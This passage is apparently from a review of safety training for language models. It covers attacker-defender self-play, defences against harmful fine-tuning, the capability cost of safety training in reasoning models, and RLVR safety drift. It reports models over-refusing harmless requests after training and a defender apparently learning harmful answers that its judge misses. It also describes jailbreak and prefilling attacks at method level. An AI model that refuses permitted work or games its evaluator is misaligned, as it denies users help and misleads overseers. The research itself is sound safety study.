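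$$\max_{\pi_A}\;\mathbb{E}[R_A]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_A\,\|\,\pi_{A,\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad \max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}[R_D]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_D\,\|\,\pi_{D,\mathrm{ref}})$$

The rewards R_A and R_D are implicit. A judge compares two answers and picks the better one, and DPO trains both players on its choices. For harmless requests, the judge prefers the more compliant answer, which rewards the defender for being useful.

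Paulus and colleagues claim that the game has a unique equilibrium because the defender's best answer to a prompt does not depend on the attacker. That reason would hold if the defender knew whether the seed request was harmful, but the defender sees only the rewritten prompt. If harmful and harmless seeds can be rewritten into the same prompt, the best answer depends on how often the attacker produces that prompt from each kind of seed.

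MAGIC also has two models but updates them in turn with GRPO, freezing one while the other trains. The attacker first learns from example attacks, because an aligned model often refuses to write attacks. The game then uses 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless seed requests. The defender's score has the same two parts as in Self-RedTeam, and the attacker receives the negative of that score plus a reward for correct formatting.

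### Safety gains and what they cost

All three methods were tried on the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives percentages before and after training, as reported by each method's developers. The requests come from WildJailbreak, and AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a GPT-4 model.

| Method and model | Harmful answers to disguised harmful requests | Harmless requests answered, though they look harmful | AlpacaEval 2 |
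|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen | 86.4 → 48.9 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 33.4 → 34.9 |
| AdvGame, Qwen | 69.6 → 8.5 | 100.0 → 94.4 | 29.9 → 27.6 |
| MAGIC, Qwen | 70.1 → 19.8 | 99.2 → 96.8 | 33.7 → 33.2 |
| Self-RedTeam, Llama | 67.5 → 21.4 | 98.4 → 93.6 | 24.7 → 21.4 |
| AdvGame, Llama | 58.6 → 6.4 | 98.8 → 69.9 | 29.9 → 32.8 |
| MAGIC, Llama | 65.9 → 14.7 | 99.2 → 96.8 | 24.2 → 24.1 |

The starting figures for the same Qwen model range from 69.6 to 86.4 per cent, probably because the judges differ. Changes within a row are therefore more reliable than comparisons between rows.

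AdvGame produced the safest version of both models, but its Llama model refused almost a third of the harmless requests that look harmful. Paulus and colleagues describe compliance as only slightly lower. On XSTest, the same model answered more harmless requests than before training (88.0 per cent, up from 84.4), so its refusals seem concentrated on requests written in the style of an attack. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed, with Qwen staying at 71.8 per cent and Llama going from 69.3 to 69.1.

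MAGIC had little effect on general ability in the two smaller models, except that the smaller Qwen model's GPQA score fell from 34.2 to 30.8 per cent. On Qwen2.5-14B, however, AlpacaEval fell from 38.1 to 31.0 and GPQA from 38.1 to 33.7, which contradicts the claim that the method does not compromise helpfulness.

A model can become less useful even if it doesn't refuse more harmless requests. After Qwen2.5-14B trained on the Self-RedTeam game alone, it answered slightly more harmless XSTest requests, but its AlpacaEval score fell from 36.9 to 21.0. Liu and colleagues therefore add supervised fine-tuning on 30,000 of the model's own answers to ordinary and harmless prompts, which raised the score to 38.1. The private reasoning format probably caused the loss, because the model scored 37.7 after self-play without it. MAGIC leaves this format out for the defender for a similar reason. But the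 Llama model trained by self-play without private reasoning answered only 52.8 per cent of the harmless requests that look harmful, so the format also seems to help that model distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones.

The choice of judge can make safety gains look larger than they are. MAGIC uses the same model, Qwen3Guard, to train the defender and to score most of the tests. The share of plain HarmBench requests that Qwen2.5-7B answered harmfully fell from 25.0 to 1.9 per cent when scored by Qwen3Guard, but only from 25.6 to 13.4 per cent in a separate test scored by GPT-4o. The test settings may also differ, but part of the gap is probably due to the defender learning to give harmful answers that Qwen3Guard misses. Self-RedTeam's gains held up better when the judge changed. A Qwen2.5-7B model trained with Qwen3Guard and scored by WildGuard gave harmful answers to 44.1 per cent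 of the disguised requests, compared with 86.4 per cent before training.

### How much the opponent contributes

All three teams also trained a defender against fixed attacks or a frozen attacker to test whether an adapting attacker matters. On Qwen2.5-14B, Self-RedTeam reduced harmful answers on WildJailbreak to 37.2 per cent, compared with 50.5 per cent for a defender trained on fixed attacks with the same extra fine-tuning. For AdvGame on Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 8.5 per cent with an adapting attacker and 16.6 per cent with a fixed one.

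Other parts of AdvGame mattered more. The share of harmful answers rose to 30.8 per cent when the judge scored answers one at a time instead of comparing them. It rose to 49.5 per cent when the training text came from the current models instead of from versions whose weights are a running average over recent steps.

In MAGIC, the defender trained against a frozen attacker gave harmful answers to 12.7 per cent of WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 19.8 for the full method, in which the attacker adapts. But it answered only 81.2 per cent of harmless XSTest requests, compared with 94.5 for the full method, and did much worse on AlpacaEval. The adapting attacker therefore mainly made the defender less cautious. Wen and colleagues also trained a defender on harmful prompts alone, with no attacker. It answered only 49.6 per cent of the harmless requests that look harmful, down from 99.2, which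 again shows that this kind of training pushes a model towards refusing everything.

Training against an attacker protects best against the kinds of attack that attacker can find. AdvGame's attacker writes readable text. Against PAIR, an automated attack that keeps rewriting a readable prompt, AdvGame's Qwen defender gave harmful answers to 7.2 per cent of HarmBench requests, down from 45.0. Against GCG, which uses the model's gradients and can produce unreadable strings, the rate fell less, from 61.6 to 25.3 per cent. That is slightly worse than the 23.4 per cent that Paulus and colleagues measured for Self-RedTeam.

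### Small changes to the weights

The opponent can also change the model's weights. The usual setting is a company that lets customers fine-tune its model on their own data, which may include harmful examples. Let h(w) be the loss of the model with weights w on a set of harmful answers. A low h means the model readily gives such answers, so the most damaging small change is the one that lowers h the most. For a change of length α, this is approximately a step against the gradient of h.

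Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, the same group that later coined "safety tax", build this step into safety training:

$$\min_{w}\;f(w)+\lambda\left[h(w)-h\!\left(w-\alpha\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}\right)\right]$$

f is the loss on safe answers to harmful prompts, and λ is a fixed weight. The inner step simulates one harmful update, and the outer step changes w so that this update lowers the harmful loss by less. For small α, the bracket is roughly α times the length of the gradient, so training flattens the harmful loss, and the model then learns more slowly from harmful examples. The objective has no term for harmless prompts, so it does not rule out a model that refuses everything. Usefulness has to come from the customer's fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues report average harmful-response rates up to 17 points lower than with Vaccine, an earlier min-max method, and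 similar task accuracy.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Panacea*, use similar mathematics for a different purpose. Their problem is a max-max:

$$\max_{w}\max_{\|\varepsilon\|\le\rho}\;\lambda\left[h(w+\varepsilon)-h(w)\right]-g(w)$$

The function g is the loss on the customer's data, including any harmful examples. The inner step looks for the change ε that raises the harmful loss the most, which is approximately

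$$\varepsilon=\rho\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}$$

This is the opposite direction to Booster's simulated attack. The outer step fits the customer's task while making the harmful loss more sensitive to ε. With learning rate η, each update is

$$w\leftarrow w+\eta\left(\lambda\left[\nabla h(w+\varepsilon)-\nabla h(w)\right]-\nabla g(w)\right)$$

In Panacea, the company adds the perturbation ε to the weights when fine-tuning ends. The perturbation is therefore the remedy, and no opponent takes part in the optimisation. The term −g(w) is meant to preserve usefulness, but it measures the task loss before ε is added, so only the small size of ε protects accuracy afterwards.

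Wang and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary safety training followed by fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data contained 900 GSM8K problems and 100 harmful examples. The table shows the harmful-response rate on BeaverTails and accuracy on GSM8K, both in per cent.

| Model | Harmful: ordinary | Harmful: Booster | Harmful: Panacea | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: Booster | Accuracy: Panacea |
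|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45.8 | 42.3 | 20.1 | 16.2 | 17.6 | 16.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 37.8 | 26.4 | 10.7 | 50.3 | 52.6 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 12.5 | 13.5 | 5.2 | 65.6 | 65.6 | 65.4 |

Panacea more than halved the harmful-response rate for all three models. With 1,000 test problems, accuracy differences of one or two points could be due to chance, so the table shows no clear loss of capability. Booster made a large difference only for Gemma. One likely reason is that it prepares the model for a single harmful step, while the fine-tuning here took about 2,000 steps.

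Panacea needs careful settings to keep its loss of accuracy small. On Llama-2-7B, making λ ten times larger lowered the harmful-response rate to 5.3 per cent but also cut accuracy from 16.7 to 8.7 per cent. When the customer's data contained no harmful examples, accuracy was 15.0 per cent, compared with 16.4 for ordinary training. On AGNEWS, a news classification task, accuracy fell from 83.5 to 81.1 per cent.

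Almost all the protection comes from ε. Before the company adds it, the Llama model's harmful-response rate is 44.3 per cent. Panacea therefore suits a company that keeps the weights on its own servers, since someone with a copy could probably undo the change with a little more training. The protection also weakens when the harmful examples come from a different source from the ones used to compute ε. When such examples made up a tenth of the fine-tuning data, Panacea lowered the harmful-response rate on AdvBench, a different set of prompts, from 84.8 to 41.7 per cent.

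## Experiments that add safety to a reasoning model

A reasoning model often needs further safety training because training for reasoning tends to make it more likely to answer harmful requests. The usual remedy is to fine-tune the finished model on safe answers, without a safety constraint or multiplier.

### The safety tax study

Huang and colleagues took s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had made by fine-tuning Qwen-32B-instruct, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 refusals from one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they built, every harmful request is followed by the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", and then a refusal. In SafeChain, the refusals follow long reasoning generated by a reasoning model. The table gives percentages.

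| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers (BeaverTails) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal removed more accuracy than the reasoning training had added, leaving the model below Qwen-32B-instruct on all three tests. SafeChain data lowered accuracy by 7.09 points on average, and about half of the harmful answers remained. The DirectRefusal loss is far too large to be chance. The SafeChain loss is less clearly real, because the AIME24 drop is only three problems, but correct answers over all 728 questions fell from 586 to 548, about 2.7 standard errors if the two runs are treated as independent.

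Huang and colleagues repeated the test on two other reasoning models made from the same Qwen model, measuring accuracy only on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from 55.56 to 40.40 per cent and that of LIMO32B from 49.49 to 34.85. With SafeChain data, the DeepSeek model answered only two fewer of the 198 questions correctly, but its harmful-response rate also fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. LIMO32B lost about 8 points of accuracy with SafeChain data, and its harmful-response rate went from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent. The standard error of a GPQA difference is about 5 points, so the 8-point loss is weak evidence on its own. If the loss is real, it is not a trade-off, because the model became no safer.

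### How far the result reaches

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but they tested only one version of that order. They trained all the weights for five epochs (passes through the data) at a single learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵, and mixed in no reasoning problems. Both safety sets contained only harmful requests, so the safety training included no harmless questions that warranted a long chain of thought.

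DirectRefusal is an extreme case. Over five epochs the model is trained on the same one-sentence thought 5,000 times, and nothing in the data discourages it from shortening its reasoning on mathematics as well. Refusals may also explain some of the lost accuracy, but Huang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. Xie and colleagues measured it in s1.1-7B, a smaller model of the same series. After training on DirectRefusal, that model refused 50.2 per cent of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with none before.

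Huang and colleagues also note that they used only supervised fine-tuning and that reinforcement learning might behave differently. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller reasoning model, with the reinforcement learning method GRPO, rewarding only safety and correct formatting. Its average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 44.9 to 45.7 per cent. This result comes from one small model, but it shows that safety training a reasoning model does not always reduce its accuracy.

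### Why SafeChain's developers found no loss

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported in *SafeChain* that training on their data preserved reasoning and sometimes improved it. They took 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak and had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B answer each one five times. They kept a prompt only if Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labelled all five answers safe, and then chose one of those answers at random. This left 40,000 examples, 55 per cent of them with harmless prompts. Huang and colleagues used only 1,000 of the examples with harmful prompts, so the two teams tested quite different training sets with the same name.

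Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models. For comparison, they trained the same models on GPT-3.5's answers to the same prompts. Those answers contain no chain of thought. The table gives percentages.

| Model and data | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME24 | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench | Safe answers (StrongREJECT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before | 81.0 | 83.4 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 39.3 | 36.4 |
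| 7B, SafeChain | 79.5 | 83.6 | 33.3 | 63.4 | 39.6 | 53.4 |
| 7B, GPT-3.5 answers | 75.7 | 79.4 | 33.3 | 62.2 | 14.5 | 95.2 |
| 8B, before | 74.1 | 86.6 | 16.7 | 45.1 | 40.4 | 46.6 |
| 8B, SafeChain | 74.1 | 83.2 | 43.3 | 54.9 | 40.5 | 62.3 |
| 8B, GPT-3.5 answers | 69.7 | 70.0 | 16.7 | 51.2 | 17.4 | 98.1 |

The improvements are probably not gains in reasoning. The 7B model's HumanEval score rose about as much after training on GPT-3.5's answers as after training on SafeChain, although training on GPT-3.5's answers doesn't teach reasoning. The 8B model's jump on AIME24 starts from an oddly low score. Before SafeChain training, it solved 5 of 30 problems (17 per cent) when Jiang and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Lee and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem from the same model and measured 47.5 per cent accuracy. SafeChain training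 may only have made the model less prone to fail under greedy decoding.

Apart from AIME24, the changes in mathematics scores range from +0.2 to −3.4 points, and none clearly exceeds the noise. The loss of capability was therefore small, but so was the gain in safety, since 38 to 47 per cent of the StrongREJECT answers were still unsafe. Training on GPT-3.5's answers made both models much safer but cut their LiveCodeBench scores by more than half. Jiang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal.

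### The data-mismatch explanation

The DeepSeek model in the safety tax study lost almost no capability when trained on SafeChain data. A related DeepSeek model had written that data, and Huang and colleagues suggested that safety data may do less damage when it resembles the model's own writing. This is now the leading explanation of the safety tax.

Lee and colleagues give it a mathematical form. Suppose the training answers to a prompt follow a distribution r that contains only safe answers. Let α be the share of the reference model's own answers that are safe, and let π⁺ be the distribution of those safe answers in their original proportions. Then

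$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=-\log\alpha+\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,\pi^{+})$$

If a fifth of the reference model's answers are safe, any fully safe distribution must have a KL divergence of at least log 5, or 1.61 nats, from that model. Training on the model's own safe answers, whose distribution is π⁺, gives exactly this minimum. Training on another writer's safe answers adds the divergence of their distribution from π⁺. In the constrained problem, if every reward is zero and the penalty is 1 for harmful answers and 0 for safe ones, the best policy π_λ also approaches π⁺ as the multiplier λ grows.

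The formula covers only the prompts in the safety data, so any damage to the model's algebra must come through weights that refusals and algebra share. Only experiments can show how large that damage is. Lee and colleagues caution that the divergence alone does not determine accuracy.

The researchers' most direct test used two models of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. Each model generated safety data by the same method, then trained on the other's data. Both got worse at reasoning, with Qwen3-1.7B losing 22.6 points. That would leave it at about 42 per cent, below DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B's 53.8 per cent, so training on a weaker model's data cannot fully explain the drop.

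### Rewriting the data in the model's own words

Xie and colleagues reworded existing safety datasets. In their method, distribution-grounded refinement, the model that needs safety training first restates each chain of thought and answer in its own words. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens (word fragments) or comments on the instructions instead of following them, they keep the original.

They trained s1.1-7B with the same number of epochs and learning rate as the safety tax study. Besides DirectRefusal, they used STAR-1, which has about 1,000 examples with reasoning based on written safety policies, and R1-ACT, which has 959 examples with reasoning that always follows the same three steps. Before this training, the model's average accuracy was 57.8 per cent and its harmful-response rate on BeaverTails was 55.1 per cent.

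| Safety data | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, rewritten | Harmful answers, original | Harmful answers, rewritten | Harmless requests refused, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 50.2 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 17.1 | 4.8 | 50.8 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 40.0 | 39.9 | 18.8 |

Rewriting helped most where the original thoughts follow a fixed template. For STAR-1, whose reasoning varies with the request, it added only 3.4 points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reducing repetition rather than from familiar wording. Even with rewritten data, accuracy stayed 9 to 16 points below the starting model, with a standard error of about 1.5. Some of that loss probably comes from responses that contain no usable answer. On MMLU-Pro, which offers up to ten options per question, the model trained on the original R1-ACT scored 4.3 per cent, less than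 random guessing would.

Two further tests used DirectRefusal. In the first, accuracy fell from 56.6 to 16.4 per cent as the number of original examples rose to 600. In the second, the total was fixed at 600, and accuracy rose from 29.0 to 66.4 per cent as the rewritten share went from none to all. By this description, the first test should end and the second should start with 600 original examples, yet the two accuracy figures at that point differ by almost 13 points. This makes the size of the effect uncertain, though its direction is clear.

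Xie and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as the trained model's answers to MATH500 became less similar to the original model's. This is weaker support for the explanation than it seems, because the finding compares the model's output before and after training rather than comparing the safety data with the model's own writing. A model that starts getting problems wrong will also write different solutions, whatever the cause of the errors.

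One of their runs caused no measurable loss of accuracy. It used QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen model in compressed form, instead of training all the weights. After training on rewritten DirectRefusal data, 98.7 per cent of the model's answers to harmful prompts were safe. Its average accuracy was 59.2 per cent, up from 57.8 before training, but the difference is within the noise. The matching run on the original data can't serve as a comparison because its scores on all three sets of harmful prompts were exactly the same as before training.

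Their over-refusal figures appear to cover only the original datasets, so it is unknown whether rewriting reduces refusals of harmless requests. The type of example clearly affects over-refusal. R1-ACT, which includes harmless requests, caused the least, but when Xie and colleagues trained on just ten of its harmful examples, the model refused 56.2 per cent of the harmless XSTest requests. Training on ten examples from any of the three datasets made at least 88 per cent of answers to harmful prompts safe. Xie and colleagues infer that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has. *EvalSafetyGap* describes a similar hypothesis, that training after pretraining changes refusals more readily than broader knowledge, but reports support for it only in selected models.

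### Letting the model write its own refusals

Lee and colleagues had the model write its own training data, without an outside writer. Their method, ThinkSafe, places an instruction before each harmful prompt, telling the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. The model then writes its reasoning and refusal. It answers harmless prompts without the instruction. Llama Guard filters out unsafe answers, and the model trains on the rest with the instruction removed from the prompts.

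The instruction is necessary because selection alone favours easy prompts. SafeChain's rule keeps a prompt only if all five of the model's answers are safe, so a harmful prompt that the model answers safely half the time is kept only 3 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues selected data by that rule without the instruction, and Qwen3-8B became no safer when trained on it.

The experiments covered seven models and used LoRA for every method. The table shows starting accuracy averaged over AIME24, GSM8K, MATH500 and GPQA, and the change in points after each kind of training. The figures for harmful answers are averages over HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, and the last column gives the share of harmless XSTest requests that were refused.

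| Model | Start | Direct-Refusal | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | Harmful answers, before → after ThinkSafe | Harmless refused, DirectRefusal / ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.9 | −4.3 | −5.1 | −1.0 | 62.6 → 37.4 | 83.6 / 6.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.9 | −0.9 | −3.9 | −0.5 | 46.6 → 22.5 | 61.6 / 2.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 | +2.7 | 29.8 → 5.8 | 32.0 / 2.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.1 | +1.9 | +2.6 | +2.3 | 26.0 → 5.6 | 37.6 / 1.2 |
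| R1-Distill-1.5B | 53.8 | −0.9 | −0.2 | +3.5 | 67.0 → 55.9 | 8.4 / 1.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 69.2 | −1.5 | +0.1 | +0.4 | 57.9 → 39.2 | 43.6 / 0.4 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 67.7 | −4.7 | −3.6 | −0.1 | 52.0 → 24.9 | 50.0 / 1.6 |

ThinkSafe is the clearest case of safety training with almost no loss of capability. With eight sampled answers per question, the standard error from sampling noise is at most 1.3 points for a difference between two averages. All of ThinkSafe's losses are smaller than that. Three of its gains are larger, but they may not come from the method. Qwen3-8B improved because its GPQA score rose by 9 points, and every other safety training method in the comparison, including DirectRefusal, raised that score by at least 7. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the noise between runs is unknown.

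DirectRefusal barely reduced Qwen3-4B's accuracy, but the model then refused a third of harmless requests. Sun and colleagues' definition of the safety tax would miss nearly all of this damage. A low tax also means little if training barely changes the model. SafePath, which trains a model to begin its reasoning with "Let's think about safety first", left Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy within 0.3 points of its starting value and did not change its average harmful-response rate. The baseline matters too. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) describes its method as preserving reasoning, but the higher scores it cites are gains over a version of the method without one of its loss terms, not over the model before safety training.

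The results do not fully fit the data-mismatch explanation. Lee and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. For Qwen3-1.7B, it was 1.55 on ThinkSafe data and 7.35 on STAR-1. Yet training on STAR-1 barely changed that model's accuracy, which went from 64.9 to 65.0 per cent. STAR-1 has only 1,000 examples, so a small amount of unfamiliar text can evidently leave accuracy intact. Training on text that the model wrote itself can also lower accuracy. When Lee and colleagues deleted the reasoning from ThinkSafe's refusals, R1-Distill-8B's accuracy fell from 67.6 to 64.1 per cent and its answers became less safe.

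### Fixed answers as a second cause

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* that the source of the data is only part of the problem. Even if the model wrote the examples, supervised fine-tuning makes it imitate fixed answers and never corrects what it writes during training. Supervised fine-tuning also weights every token equally, though only a few determine whether the model helps or refuses.

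To show this, they took 500 answers that Qwen3-0.6B had written to harmful prompts and compared the model's probabilities at each token with and without an instruction to refuse. The probabilities differed most in the first ten tokens, and much less after about thirty. The difference was especially large at openers such as "Sure" and "Certainly", even after accounting for their position. A model trained by ThinkSafe still differed noticeably from the instructed model, including in the early tokens.

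Their method, OPSA, lets the model being trained write an answer y to each prompt x. A frozen copy, given an extra instruction s, supplies target probabilities at every token of that answer:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s,x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\right)$$

In practice, they average this divergence with the one in the opposite direction. For harmful prompts, s is an instruction for the frozen copy to refuse. For harmless prompts, it is an instruction to help and not to refuse. Where the two models' outputs already match, the loss is close to zero and the weights hardly change.

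Fu and colleagues compared this with ThinkSafe and SafeChain on five models, this time training all the weights. They averaged accuracy over GSM8K, MATH500, GPQA and two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP.

| Model | Start | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA | Harmful answers, ThinkSafe / OPSA | Harmless refused, ThinkSafe / OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7 | −12.7 | −7.4 | −3.7 | 19.0 / 15.4 | 14.8 / 6.4 |
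| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4 | −5.1 | −3.6 | +0.6 | 13.8 / 3.9 | 4.6 / 11.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | +0.2 | −0.7 | +2.5 | 1.1 / 1.9 | 8.1 / 6.2 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 61.2 | −1.4 | −3.6 | −0.3 | 42.0 / 32.3 | 13.9 / 6.3 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 73.0 | −3.5 | −1.9 | −1.2 | 10.0 / 8.8 | 8.0 / 4.1 |

OPSA's average change is −0.4 points, compared with −3.5 for ThinkSafe. However, OPSA lowered mathematics scores on both GSM8K and MATH500 for all five models, by between 0.4 and 11.6 points, while programming scores often rose. More than half of OPSA's average lead over ThinkSafe comes from HumanEval, which has 164 problems, each answered once. Each model comes from one training run, and the 4,096-token limit on answers may favour whichever method produces shorter reasoning.

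The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on the model's current answers, because OPSA also matches whole probability distributions instead of single sampled tokens and, unlike ThinkSafe, instructs the model not to refuse harmless prompts. Lee and colleagues had already tested the first of these differences on Qwen3-0.6B by keeping fixed answers but matching the reference model's full distribution on harmless prompts. Accuracy rose from 44.0 to 45.5 per cent, close to the 45.7 per cent they got with their version of on-policy self-distillation, and training took less than a tenth of the time. Most of the accuracy gain on that model therefore didn't require training on its current answers.

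Prefilling attacks, which start the model's response with words that suggest compliance, provide better evidence for the role of early tokens. OPSA resisted these attacks better than ThinkSafe on all five models and blocked every attempt on two of them. It did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five against PAIR, an attack that rewrites the prompt.

OPSA depends on the instruction used for harmful prompts. Fu and colleagues chose it by measuring, before training, the share of unsafe answers that it turned into safe ones. They say that stronger instructions reduced harm without increasing over-refusal, but in their detailed results, refusals of harmless WildJailbreak prompts rose between the weakest and the strongest of three instructions, from 0.3 to 23.5 per cent on Qwen3-0.6B and from 0 to 19.0 per cent on Qwen3-1.7B.

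### How far training moves the weights

ThinkSafe barely reduced accuracy in Lee and colleagues' tests but reduced it on all five models in Fu and colleagues' tests. Both teams' data came from the same prompts and method, so the most likely reason is that Lee's team used LoRA and Fu's team used full fine-tuning. On the three tests that both teams ran with Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy fell by at most 1.8 points per test with LoRA and by 5 to 13 with full fine-tuning. DirectRefusal also reduced accuracy less with LoRA (at most 5 points) than with full fine-tuning (15 to 39 points) across studies, although the full fine-tuning used a higher learning rate and the models differed.

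A mismatch in the data therefore seems to matter most when training can change the weights a lot. Gradient projection is meant to control these changes more precisely by removing the part of each safety update that would harm reasoning.

Smaller updates can also improve safety less. After ThinkSafe training, Qwen3-0.6B still gave harmful answers to 37.4 per cent of prompts under LoRA, compared with 19.0 per cent under full fine-tuning, though the two teams generated answers under different settings. None of these experiments compared accuracy at equal rates of harmful responses and over-refusal, as a fair comparison would. A training run with explicit limits on both would hold them equal.

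## Experiments that add capability to a safe model

Fine-tuning a safe model for a new skill can weaken its refusal of harmful requests, yet developers often add no safety term and trust that the model will keep refusing. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* by fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo and having GPT-4 score the models' answers to 330 harmful requests. Training on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer nearly any harmful request. Ten examples with no toxic content, written to make the model put obedience first, had a similar effect on both models. Ordinary instruction data such as Alpaca also weakened safety, though less.

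Qi and colleagues suggested two causes for the damage from harmless data. The model may forget its safety training as its weights change, or helpfulness and harmlessness may be in tension. Later experiments suggest a third, that the model can still refuse but no longer does. They also show that the damage varies widely with the training method, the model and the way researchers measure harm.

### A formula for safety drift

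The main contrary result concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, claim that RLVR can improve reasoning without weakening safety. Their theory groups a model's possible answers to a prompt into paths r, which are patterns of reasoning. Each path has a fixed probability g(r) of earning the reward and a fixed probability s(r) of being safe. Since the training objective has a KL penalty but no cost, the best policy is π_λ with λ = 0:

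$$p^{*}(r\mid x)=\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(r\mid x)\,w(r)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]},\qquad w(r)=\exp\!\left(\frac{g(r)}{\beta}\right)$$

The resulting change in safety is

$$\mathbb{E}_{*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[s]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]}$$

The covariance is negative if the paths that earn more reward tend to be less safe. Cho and colleagues state this result as an upper bound on the size of the drift, but their proof shows that the two sides are equal. If success and safety are statistically independent under the reference model, the covariance is zero and safety does not change. Otherwise, the drift is at most √χ², where χ² is the average squared relative change in the path probabilities:

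$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\left[\left(\frac{p^{*}(r\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(r\mid x)}-1\right)^2\right]$$

Suppose the reference model refuses a chemistry question half the time. A refusal is always safe and has a reward of 0, while an answer has a reward of 1 and is safe 80 per cent of the time. The reference model is therefore safe 90 per cent of the time. With β = 1, the best policy answers 73 per cent of the time and is safe 85.4 per cent of the time, so safety falls by 4.6 points, while the bound allows a fall of 46. As β approaches zero, the best policy always answers and safety falls by 10 points, but the bound no longer rules anything out because it allows a fall of 100 points.

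When the reward is binary (right or wrong), the bound approaches √((1 − p)/p) as β shrinks, where p is the reference model's success rate on the prompt. The bound is therefore informative only for prompts that the reference model already gets right more than half the time. Cho and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter models with β = 0.0001 and their 32-billion-parameter model with β = 0.001, so this limiting case applies to their experiments.

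### Whether the conditions hold

Independence holds trivially for most harmful prompts. A mathematics checker gives every reply to a request for a poison a reward of zero, so w is constant and the formula predicts no drift. But the same reasoning would also predict no drift under supervised fine-tuning, since an unrestricted model could learn to imitate mathematics solutions without changing its answers about poisons. In a real network, the two kinds of prompt share weights. The theory omits this, as does the shared-prompt theorem, so it cannot explain why reinforcement learning would be safer than supervised fine-tuning. Independence is also likely to fail where the task and the hazard overlap, for example if the model is rewarded for writing code that breaks into a system.

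The formula also assumes a KL penalty and a policy trained to the optimum. Some developers drop the penalty. For example, the GRPO recipe in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) sets its coefficient β to zero, which leaves exp(g/β) undefined. Such a model probably stays near its starting point because the learning rate is small and the algorithm clips each update. Cho and colleagues use a weak penalty and stop training early, and stopping early may do more than the penalty to keep their model near its starting point.

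### What the RLVR experiments found

Cho and colleagues compared six RLVR models and two imitation models with the models they started from. The imitation models, OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, learned from written reasoning traces. The researchers tested the models on 1,418 harmful prompts from five sets: 1,000 from BeaverTails, 178 on hate speech, 100 on physical safety, 100 general harmful questions and 40 on controversial topics. One classifier judged whether each answer was harmful, and another scored its harmfulness from 0 to 4.

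Across all prompts, RLVR lowered the harmful-response rate by 3.2 points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.3 to 4.1), while imitation raised it by 24.8 points. The average harmfulness score fell by 0.02 with RLVR and rose by 0.83 with imitation. The table breaks the first result down by model. Its third column weights the five prompt sets by size.

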